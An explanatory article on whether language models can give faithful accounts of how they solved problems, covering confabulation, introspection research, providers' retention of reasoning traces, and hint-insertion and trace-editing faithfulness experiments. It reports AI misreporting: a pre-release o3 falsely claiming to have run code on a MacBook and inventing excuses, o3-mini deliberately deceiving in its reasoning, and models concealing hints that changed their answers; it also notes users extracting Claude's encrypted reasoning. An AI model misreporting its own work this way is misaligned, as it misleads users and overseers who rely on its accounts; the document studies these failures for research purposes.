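# Can a language model say truthfully how it solved a problem?

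## What counts as a faithful account of a solution

A large language model, such as those behind Claude, Gemini and GPT, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People increasingly use these models to solve problems in mathematics and science, including some that specialists had failed to solve for decades. When asked how it found a solution, a model will usually give a fluent account of what it noticed, what it tried and what finally worked. Checking the solution does not show whether that account is true.

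Suppose a user asks a model to solve x² − 5x = 6. The model substitutes whole numbers in turn, starting from 1, until it finds that 6 works. It then tries −1, which also works. When the user asks how it solved the equation, the model replies that it moved the 6 to the left side, factored x² − 5x − 6 into (x − 6)(x + 1) and read off the solutions. The mathematics in that reply is correct, but the reply is a false account of how the model solved the equation, because it did no factoring.

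### How a model writes

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model reads its context, which is the text available to it, including its own output so far. Anthropic likens the context to a "working memory", separate from the huge body of text on which the company trained the model. The network converts the context into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the context, and then the process repeats. The numerical processing inside the network is its internal computation, and none of it enters the context except the chosen token that results.

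The model draws each token at random. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, gives the standard rule for the probabilities: if token i has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature. If the only possible openings for the quadratic are "Factor", with a score of 2, and "Try", with a score of 1, the model opens with "Factor" about 73% of the time at T = 1. Halving the temperature raises that to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single draw can commit the model to a different method.

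Two independent runs may solve the same equation in different ways. Anthropic warns its customers that even a temperature of zero, which should always select the most likely token, does not guarantee identical outputs.

Most current models write at length before they answer. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), the model samples a reasoning trace token by token until it produces an end marker, then samples the answer based on both the question and the trace. The model uses the trace to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to this feature of Claude. Claude's users never see the raw trace. At most they see a reasoning summary, a shortened version written by a different model.

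*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) expresses the probability of an answer a to a problem x as the sum, over every possible trace z, of the probability of getting z and a together. Factoring, trial and error, and the quadratic formula all contribute to the total for "6 and −1", so the answer alone is not enough for anyone, or for the model itself, to identify which of them occurred in a given run.

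### Four things "how it solved the problem" can mean

An account can be true of one part of the process and false of another, so it matters which part the question is about.

At the most basic level, an account could be faithful to the model's internal computation. For the quadratic, that is how the network got from the number 6 to the value 36 − 30 and what made it stop there. The network may have computed both answers before the trace reached them. The written trials would then not be how it found them, and "I tried numbers" would be accurate about the text but wrong about the computation. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

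Someone else may mean the reasoning trace, which for the quadratic is the written series of substitutions. People who ask to see a model's working usually mean this.

An account could also describe the whole search over several runs. Say the user ran the model five times, and in four runs it made a sign error, solved x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and returned 2 and 3. The user substituted those numbers, saw that they failed and kept the fifth run. The fifth trace could record its own run perfectly and still omit this checking and selection, without which the user might well have ended up with 2 and 3.

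The logical argument of the finished solution is different again. Since (x − 6)(x + 1) = 0, and a product is zero only when one of its factors is, x must be 6 or −1. This argument holds regardless of who found it or how. A logical argument can even be complete without giving anyone much understanding. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. McBurnett (2026) points out in *After the heroes* that no human has read it through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, published the code without an explanation in ordinary language.

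In ordinary speech, people don't separate the logical argument for an answer from the history of how they reached it. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017), a philosophical paper on the reasons people give for their choices, distinguishes explaining a choice (what caused it) from justifying it (the reasons in its favour), and notes that "why did you choose this?" can be a request for either. "How did you get 6 and −1?" has the same ambiguity. "The equation factors as (x − 6)(x + 1) = 0" is a good justification, but "I factored it" is a claim about the past, and in the example it is false.

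### Faithful, plausible, correct, complete

The usual terms for this come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where NLP stands for natural language processing. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. "I factored it" is very plausible, since factoring is the textbook method, but it is unfaithful.

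Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

They conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. A reader who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Usefulness is no better a measure. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions but would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

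The quadratic account is easy to check if it is about the trace and someone has kept the trace, but claims about the internal computation are much harder. Sun (2026) observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that there is no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which can give conflicting results.

Whether an account is faithful doesn't depend on whether the solution is correct. Suppose a model is asked to solve x² + 5x + 6 = 0 but misreads the sign, factors x² − 5x + 6 and answers "2 and 3". If it reports that it factored x² − 5x + 6, its account is faithful even though its answer is wrong.

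An account can be faithful in what it says and still be incomplete. Suppose that, in a variation on the example, the model makes the sign slip, gets 2 and 3, and checks them. Both give −6, but the equation needs 6. The model then works outward from 2 and 3 in both directions: 1 and 4 give −4, 0 and 5 give 0, and −1 and 6 give 6. When asked afterwards, it says that it tried whole numbers until −1 and 6 worked. This is true, but it leaves out the failed factoring, which supplied the starting point for the search.

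Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. A network's computation is spread over many parts, and a written narrative has to compress and select, so an omission does not by itself prove an explanation unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had similarly observed that every explanation is an approximation and loses information, and they wanted researchers to grade faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail. A sensible standard for completeness is that the account leaves out nothing that mattered to the result.

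The distinction can be used to excuse misleading accounts, though. If the user had mentioned that a friend got 6 and −1, and the model had only checked those two numbers, then "I substituted 6 and −1 and both satisfy the equation" would be true but would mislead a reader about where the answer came from.

### Confabulation, luck and privileged access

People also give false accounts of how they solved problems. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) include "How did you solve this problem?" among the questions that people answer readily and often wrongly. They describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight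 to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked where the idea came from, they said that it had just dawned on them, and one, a psychology professor, described imagery of monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some had also seen a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

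Psychologists call this confabulation, a false account that fills a gap with something plausible, without intent to deceive. Models produce similar texts. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included the claim that the model had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. They think the model was most likely imitating the many human descriptions of writing in its training data.

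A person who confabulates believes the story they tell, but we cannot conclude that a model believes its explanation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) more cautiously describes a structural analogue of confabulation, in which a system built to produce probable text produces a probable explanation. Some people also use "confabulation" for any falsehood a model produces. *Confabulation* (2024) criticises that looser use, and the narrower sense is more useful here.

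An account can also be true by luck. Suppose the model did factor the equation this time, but the trace is gone. Asked how it found the answer, the model says "I factored it" only because people usually solve quadratics that way. The statement is true, but the model would have said the same if it had tried numbers instead. Nisbett and Wilson argued that correct human reports generally arise this way, when people apply a common-sense theory of what causes what and the theory happens to fit. For this reason, Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by lack of evidence rather than by falsehood. On either definition, the lucky account is not evidence of how the model solved the problem, because the model would have given the same account whatever it had done.

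A model's word would be worth more than a guess if the model had privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own processing that an outsider with the same text lacks. *Looking Inward* (2024) gives the human example of Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother and knows something that nobody watching her can know. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection in a model as learning about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They contrast this with a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report is accurate and causally linked to the fever, but anyone in the room could have made it.

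Song and colleagues were replying to Comșa and Shanahan, who require only that the report be accurate and that a causal process connect it to the internal state. By that standard, a model that correctly infers its temperature setting from the style of its own sentences is introspecting. Song and colleagues found that four models judged their own temperature no better than other models' temperature, and no better than chance. Their stricter definition suits the question of how a problem was solved. A model that rereads its trace and reports that it tried numbers is telling the truth, but any other reader of the trace could report the same thing.

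Researchers have not settled whether models have privileged access to anything, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that confabulates in one case may still truly introspect in another.

### Why anyone wants the history

A false account of how a correct solution was found matters when someone wants to use the method again, though for a single quadratic it is probably harmless. A student who hears "I factored it" learns a sound technique, but not the one that produced the answer, which was to work outward from a failed guess. Mathematicians need accurate accounts for the same reason on a larger scale, since knowing how someone came upon an idea often helps them find the next one.

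How a model solved one equation also affects how far to trust it on the next. For example, 6x² − 5x = 1 has the solutions 1 and −1/6. Factoring finds both, but a model that tries only whole numbers will never find −1/6. A user who wrongly believes that the model factored the earlier equation would expect it to solve this one too, and could not detect the mistake from the correct answer to the earlier equation.

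Credit for a solution also depends on where it came from. Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical problems, and AI systems began solving a good number of them in 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that one of these, Problem #397, turned out to have been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts about two dozen AI results on Erdős problems for which comparable literature was found only afterwards. In such cases, no one can tell from the finished proof whether the model worked the answer out or reproduced something from its training data. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the way models write, a process that "produces tokens, not citations".

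*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a misunderstanding in which people thought that one of the AI's outputs had relied on a person's mathematical observation. If it had, the solution would not have counted as autonomous, even though the proof would have been the same. The mathematician Terence Tao vouched that the solution was autonomous, and a search for earlier literature found none.

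Failures are the part of the history least likely to appear in a finished solution. A note that 2 and 3 come from a sign error would keep the next run from repeating it. Some failures are even more useful. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* describes how an unsuccessful AI attempt on the Riemann hypothesis led a mathematician to a breakthrough.

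## What a model can still consult when asked

Many doubts about models' accounts rest on an argument about memory. A model giving an account can draw only on its context and its weights, the numbers that training fixed in the network. Neither contains the attempts the model discarded, so anything it says about them is an inference, even when it reads like a recollection.

All three steps need qualifying. The step about discarded attempts matters most in practice, because whether software discards a reasoning trace depends on the model, the product and sometimes a setting the user never sees.

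### The argument, premise by premise

A model asked how it solved a problem can consult only its context and its weights, because it generates each token from the context alone, with weights that do not change during use. A model with search tools can open a file or look through old conversations, but what it finds can affect its explanation only after entering the context.

Within a single context, a model has memory beyond the words. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers for every token, and it uses these stored states whenever it generates a later token. The states can hold information that the text leaves out. For instance, while a model is still writing out trial substitutions for x² − 5x = 6, its states might already encode that 6 will work.

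But these states depend entirely on the text and the weights, and they don't outlast the text. If software deletes the trace and leaves the answer, the network has to process the answer again without the trace, and the new states for "6 and −1" contain nothing from the deleted trials. Experiments on privileged access test whether a model can put its stored states into words at all.

The weights contain no record of a run that took place after training ended. But they contain a great deal about how people and models usually solve such problems, so a model can make an educated guess about a run it has no record of. The solution may also rule out some methods. If a model gave −1/6 as a solution of 6x² − 5x = 1, it can't have found it by trying whole numbers alone. An account inferred in this way may well be true, but it doesn't depend on privileged access to the run.

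### How accurate a guess can be

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem about games in which a model has to keep a secret. In Hangman, the host picks a word and shows only where the guessed letters occur. Suppose the board reads "_ a _ e", which fits both "lake" and "game", and the player guesses L. The host must fill in the L if the word is "lake" and say there isn't one if it is "game". A model that sees only the conversation sees the same text either way, so it gives each reply the same probability whichever word it picked. It therefore can't be reliably right in both cases, and choosing its reply at random doesn't help.

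The same reasoning limits how accurate the model's accounts can be. Suppose that in runs ending in the answer "6 and −1", the model factored the equation 70% of the time and tried numbers 30% of the time, and that it can later consult only the question and answer. It will then say "I factored it" with some probability p, which is the same whichever method it used. Its chance of being right is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). This is highest when p = 1, so the best policy is always to say "I factored it", which is right 70% of the time but wrong in every run where the model tried numbers. If the model instead says it 70% of the time, to match the true proportions, it is right only 58% of the time.

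In general, if a model has no memory of its run, its account can be right no more often than the most common solution path occurs among runs that produce the same text. If nearly all of those runs take the same path, a model that describes that path will nearly always be right.

Baldelli and colleagues also measured what happens when the trace disappears. Four open models hosted 50 games of Hangman in each condition. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether its word was a given candidate, either the revealed word or one of four others that fitted the board. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four, and had not given its word away earlier.

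| Model | Reasoning discarded each turn | All reasoning kept | Short private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The models and the game are the same in the first two columns, so the gap between them is hard to explain except by the models' access to their reasoning. Larger models did only slightly better without it. The researchers also tried four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation. These passed between 0% and 14% of games, because the secret word had never appeared in the conversation and so could not be retrieved.

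Without its reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B typically denied every candidate. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several different words in Hangman, which is confabulation about its earlier choice. The test pushed models towards false answers, because the researchers told them to reply only "yes" or "no", which left them no way to say they no longer had the word.

Keeping the reasoning was not always enough. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. With all their reasoning kept, Qwen3 235B passed 82% of the time, but Qwen3 32B passed only 16%.

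### Four situations

What a model can consult depends on what has happened between the solution and the question.

**The trace is still in context.** The model can reread its substitutions and report them. There is good evidence that models can read retained traces. *Preserved thinking*, a notice from Anthropic to its customers, reports that people got Claude to print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that came before an encrypted trace. Anthropic changed its software to prevent this.

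A model that can read its trace may still misreport it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for top-five lists, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They planted a sentence in the trace telling the model to leave out an item that nearly always appeared, such as Albert Einstein. The sentence gave either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible-sounding one (pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name). The models usually left the item out. When the researchers asked why, the three models gave the extreme reason in 1%, 5% and 18% of runs, and the plausible-sounding one in 14%, 35% and 71%. Otherwise they typically gave an unrelated reason, such as covering a range of fields.

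Some replies described the planted instruction in detail, so the model could evidently still read it in those runs. If it could also read it in the others, the false accounts weren't caused by losing access to the instruction. The difference between the wild and the reasonable reasons also suggests another cause, perhaps training that discourages models from writing anything hateful or embarrassing. When the researchers put the same kind of instruction in the user's message, the models attributed the omission to the user.

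The figures are low partly because Hao and colleagues asked the question in all 30,000 runs with a planted reason, including those in which the item was still on the list. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 44% of the runs with a reasonable-sounding reason. In those runs, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" has no true answer, because the model did mention him.

**Software removed the trace after the answer.** Like the Hangman host without its word, the model now has the question and "6 and −1" but no record of its working. A user can easily miss this because nothing on the screen marks the gap. The problem is worse if the model justified its answer by adding "this factors as (x − 6)(x + 1)", because it may later treat that line as a record of what it did.

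**A new conversation contains only the solution.** The model has also lost the user's earlier messages, including any hint from a friend who got 6 and −1. It can't tell whether it wrote the solution. If the user pastes in someone else's proof and asks "How did you find this?", the user is assuming that the model found it, and a fluent answer will sound much the same as one about the model's own proof.

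If the solution came from another run, the model may have a complete trace of the wrong attempt. For example, if only the last of five runs succeeds, and the user shows that answer to the first run and asks how it solved the problem, the first run may faithfully describe its own factoring, which had nothing to do with the successful solution.

The same thing can happen within a single conversation, when software switches models partway through. Anthropic's technical guide to preserved thinking gives several reasons for a switch, such as a fallback after one model refuses a request. Some models can't read others' traces. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read those of Claude Fable 5.1, so if the software switches from Fable to Opus after Fable solves a problem, Opus can't consult the trace when the user asks "How did you solve it?"

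### What providers keep

Until recently, companies usually removed reasoning from earlier turns. When GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's main model, the company's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, showed a conversation that kept each question and answer but discarded the reasoning. OpenAI changed the default in 2026 with GPT-5.6 models, which now receive any available reasoning from earlier turns. The developer still has to link each request to the previous ones or resend the full history. Reasoning does not carry over between model families, so GPT-5.6 cannot use reasoning from GPT-5.5.

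Anthropic made a similar change. According to its *Context windows*, its software keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models, and strips it for older models. Developers can override either default, and Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that keeps reasoning from only the last few turns.

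Google returns Gemini's reasoning to developers in an encrypted form called a thought signature. Google's *Thought signatures* warns that without it the model "forgets" its reasoning steps while it waits for a tool. For Gemini 3, a request fails if the developer leaves out a signature that the current tool use requires. For ordinary text replies, Google only recommends sending the signature back. Leaving it out causes no error, so an application can lose the reasoning without its developer noticing. Google also omits earlier thoughts from the context when a developer has edited the conversation before them or passed them to an incompatible model.

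Within one conversation, current models can therefore often still consult their earlier reasoning. That reasoning is gone in a new conversation or a separate run, and often after a switch to another model.

Retaining a model's reasoning has not made its accounts easier for outsiders to check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep the raw reasoning hidden or encrypted, so a model may be able to consult a trace that the user can't read. Anthropic encrypts it to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. Developers can at least find out whether Claude had the trace, because Anthropic's software lists any reasoning blocks it dropped from a request.

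### Long sessions and memory tools

A model that works for hours on a problem can fill its context. Some software then deletes the oldest text, and other software replaces older parts of the session with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of how much a model loses when it can no longer see its earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, and once the context exceeded 175,000 characters, it also cut the oldest messages. The model could still see a record of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. It scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of cutting old messages, the score rose to 38.3%,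 and the model produced a sixth as much output.

OpenAI changed both settings between those two scores, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from keeping reasoning and how much from compaction. The company also had an interest in showing that its settings work better. The test measured how well the model played, not how accurately it explained its play, but it bears on how well a model can reconstruct its reasons from a list of its actions. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have easily recovered its plans from the moves and notes, losing the plans should have lowered its score much less.

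With compaction, a model's later account of its early work depends on the summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes this summary itself, and developers can keep the latest turns word for word. They can also replace the summary instructions when the standard summary "drops something a later turn needs". A summary can contain enough to continue the work but leave out how the earlier work was done. For example, if a sign error gave the model its starting point for the quadratic, the summary "6 and −1 both check" is enough to continue, but any later account based on it will omit the error. If the summary contains a mistake, the model can report the summary accurately and still give a false history.

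OpenAI's equivalent carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", but OpenAI does not intend people to be able to interpret it, so a user can't check what the model has left to work from. Sometimes the user has more of the conversation than the model does. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that the developer's application keeps the full, unmodified conversation while Claude receives an edited version. The application could restore the missing text before asking Claude how it solved a problem.

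A memory tool lets a model save notes outside its context and read them later. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its software for testing models, describes a default setting that warns a model to save what it needs before compaction begins. Notes written during the work can preserve facts that the finished solution leaves out. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has described one such log, which a model kept during a mathematical search.

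Notes help only if the model writes them. For the Hangman results in the table, a fixed routine had the model update its notes every turn, and the notes were typically under 100 tokens long. When Qwen3 32B could choose when to update its notes, it passed 12% of games, down from 92%.

### The model that claimed to own a laptop

The best-known case of a model describing work it had not done is in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The model, an early version of OpenAI's o3, could not run code in these tests. When a user asked for a large random prime number, o3 gave a number and said it had generated and tested it with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake and said the original was lost because it had closed the program. In another conversation,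 o3 said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT.

Transluce's researchers found the first cases by talking to o3 themselves. They then had AI agents hold many more conversations designed to bring out the behaviour, and searched the transcripts with software. They also found that OpenAI's o-series models, which reason before they answer, falsely claimed to have run code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason first. Because the agents were trying to provoke false claims, these results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

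The researchers suggested that discarded reasoning contributed. OpenAI's software removed o3's reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how it had obtained a number, the model had no record of having made it up. It could plausibly have invented a story about a Python program to explain the number. This would also help explain why the reasoning models did worse, since the others had no hidden reasoning to discard.

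That explanation fits the excuses much better than the original claims. When o3 first said it had tested the number with a program, its trace from that turn was still in context. Transluce listed several other possible causes. Training may reward a correct answer without rewarding an admission that the model can't do something. o3 may have learned habits while it had code tools and kept them when it didn't. Models also tend to go along with a user's assumptions, and a user who asks "What did your program print?" assumes there was a program.

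Some false claims look deliberate in the model's reasoning trace. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, tasks beyond its ability, such as working through an algorithm exactly as written. They report that the reasoning frequently revealed intentional deception, and they suggest that this may result from how OpenAI trains models to reason about written rules. Missing memory can't explain a false claim that the model plans in the trace just before making it. Transluce could not look for such plans in o3 because OpenAI hides its raw reasoning. Rerunning the Transluce conversations with o3's earlier reasoning kept in context would show how many of the later excuses depend on that reasoning being removed.

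Newer models make fewer false claims of this kind. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that deceptive responses, which include false claims about actions, had fallen from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% on conversations typical of ChatGPT. But the memory problem persisted. Baldelli and colleagues documented cases of models losing track of their secret words in Hangman with GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released after GPT-5. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of training in which a model learns to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. Such training could help when the evidence is still in context, but it can't restore a deleted trace.

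### What people can report about their own thinking

People's explanations of their own behavior fail in some of the same ways. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares models' explanations with studies of split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been largely disconnected by surgery. When the hemisphere that doesn't control speech starts an action, the patient still explains it, even though the hemisphere that controls speech has no access to the real cause. This is the closest human case to a model explaining a solution when the trace of how it was produced is gone.

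Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is different, because most of it comes from healthy people describing something that had just happened. In one of their own experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. The shoppers had never noticed the effect of position, so they could not have forgotten it. A model's internal computation may be similar, since keeping the whole trace does not help if the cause of an answer never appeared in it.

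The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on when and how someone asks for it. In their theory, people can report the information they are attending to, which stays briefly in short-term memory. People who think aloud while solving a problem report this information directly, and a report immediately after a short task can still draw on some of it. Later, people have to retrieve what they can from long-term memory and may fill the gaps by inference. Ericsson and Simon argued that many of the failures in Nisbett and Wilson's review came from asking about things people had never attended to or no longer remembered, often with general questions about why they had acted as they did.

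They accepted that some processes leave nothing to report. A person who recognises a face can say whose it is but not how they recognised it, so even an accurate report may be incomplete. They also distinguished thinking aloud from explaining. Asking people to justify each step as they go can change how they solve the problem.

The Hangman results fit this theory well. Models could usually identify the word they had chosen if they had kept their reasoning, but usually not if they had lost it. The results with planted reasons in Hao and colleagues' experiment fit less well, if the models could still read those reasons.

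A model's memory also fails more abruptly than a person's. Software can remove a whole trace at once and leave no sign in the context that it existed, whereas people forget gradually and often know they have forgotten.

Ericsson and Simon's advice applies fairly directly to models. A user who wants the history of a solution should ask in the same conversation, before any compaction, what the model tried and in what order, rather than why it chose a method. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave confident, mistaken answers to that kind of "why" question.

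## Whether the written reasoning did the work

A model that can reread its whole trace may still misdescribe how it found an answer, because the written steps may not have produced that answer. For instance, the network could have reached 6 and −1 before it wrote the trial substitutions for x² − 5x = 6.

Researchers test whether the written reasoning affected the answer by altering the question, the reasoning or the network, and checking whether the answer changes as it would if the model had relied on that reasoning.

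### Planted hints

Suppose someone adds "I think it's C" to a multiple-choice question, and the model switches from B to C. The remark caused the switch, so a complete trace would mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts whose examples all had the correct option in the same position, and the models often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong options.

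In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models that reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint and looked only at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models. Each model first answered 498 general-exam and graduate-level science questions without hints. It then answered every question six more times, each with a different hint towards the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. One kind of hint, which only moved the target option to first place, changed too few answers to analyse.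 The other five kinds changed 10,276 answers.

| Hint | Answers changed | Traces acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

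The overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size explained little of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test and on how the traces are judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test but 74.8% in Young's, which worded the hints more explicitly and may have used an updated version of the model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reported 59% for R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. For the professor hint, Young's alternative judging method, which accepted any trace containing certain phrases, gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Many traces evidently included a mention of the professor but no acknowledgement that the opinion had influenced the answer.

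Some of the apparent omissions may also be due to chance. Young compared one run without the hint to one run with it. On a hard question, a model whose answer varies between two options will sometimes switch even if the hint had no effect, and then the trace has no influence from the hint to report. Still, no study found a model that always acknowledged the hints that changed its answers.

Young's comparison of traces with final answers is probably more important for anyone who relies on a model's account. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only about 28.6% of the answers addressed to the user. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. When a company hides the raw trace, the user sees only the answer, which is much more likely to omit the hint.

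Models acknowledge hints far more often when asked directly, but their replies reveal little about how they reached their answers. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) found that 11 models mentioned a planted hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. When asked afterward whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question was still in context, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it, whether or not the hint had affected its answer. The 20.7% figure also includes trials in which the hint did not change the model's answer.

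Mehta also told models in advance to report any hints. They then reported hints in 68.2% of the questions that contained none. That figure may be too high, because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also appear in "I notice no hints".

### Cutting the trace short or corrupting it

Hint tests show whether a trace leaves out a known cause, but not whether the steps it includes affected the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by damaging the trace. The study used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

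The researchers made the model answer each question with none of its reasoning trace, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on up to the full trace. If the model gives the same answer with no trace as with the full one, the written steps probably didn't determine the answer. Having the full trace rather than none changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and a third on elementary science, compared with more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

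The researchers also inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. One algebra problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still said 24%, so the changed figure in the trace had affected the answer.

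The researchers also replaced the trace with rows of dots to test whether the extra tokens helped by giving the network more time to compute. Accuracy was no better than with no trace. To test whether the exact wording carried information that a human reader would miss, they paraphrased the traces, which worked about as well as the originals. For that model, any benefit from the trace seems to have come from its ordinary meaning.

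Larger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of the one with 175 billion. On sums of two to sixteen numbers, models relied on their traces less as they grew larger and more as the sums became harder. A trace is therefore more likely to have no effect on the answer when the problem is easy for the model that wrote it.

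An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a network may be able to reach the same result in more than one way. When researchers delete the trace, it may use a method that it would not otherwise have used. Editing a trace can also produce text unlike anything the model would write, and the model may be reacting to that strangeness. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without a trace mostly on questions where they already strongly favoured one answer, but that unfaithful traces were more common where their initial preference was weak.

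### Opposite answers to the same comparison

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints or editing anything. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, in a separate run, whether Y was bigger than X. They removed pairs where the same answer to both questions could be right.

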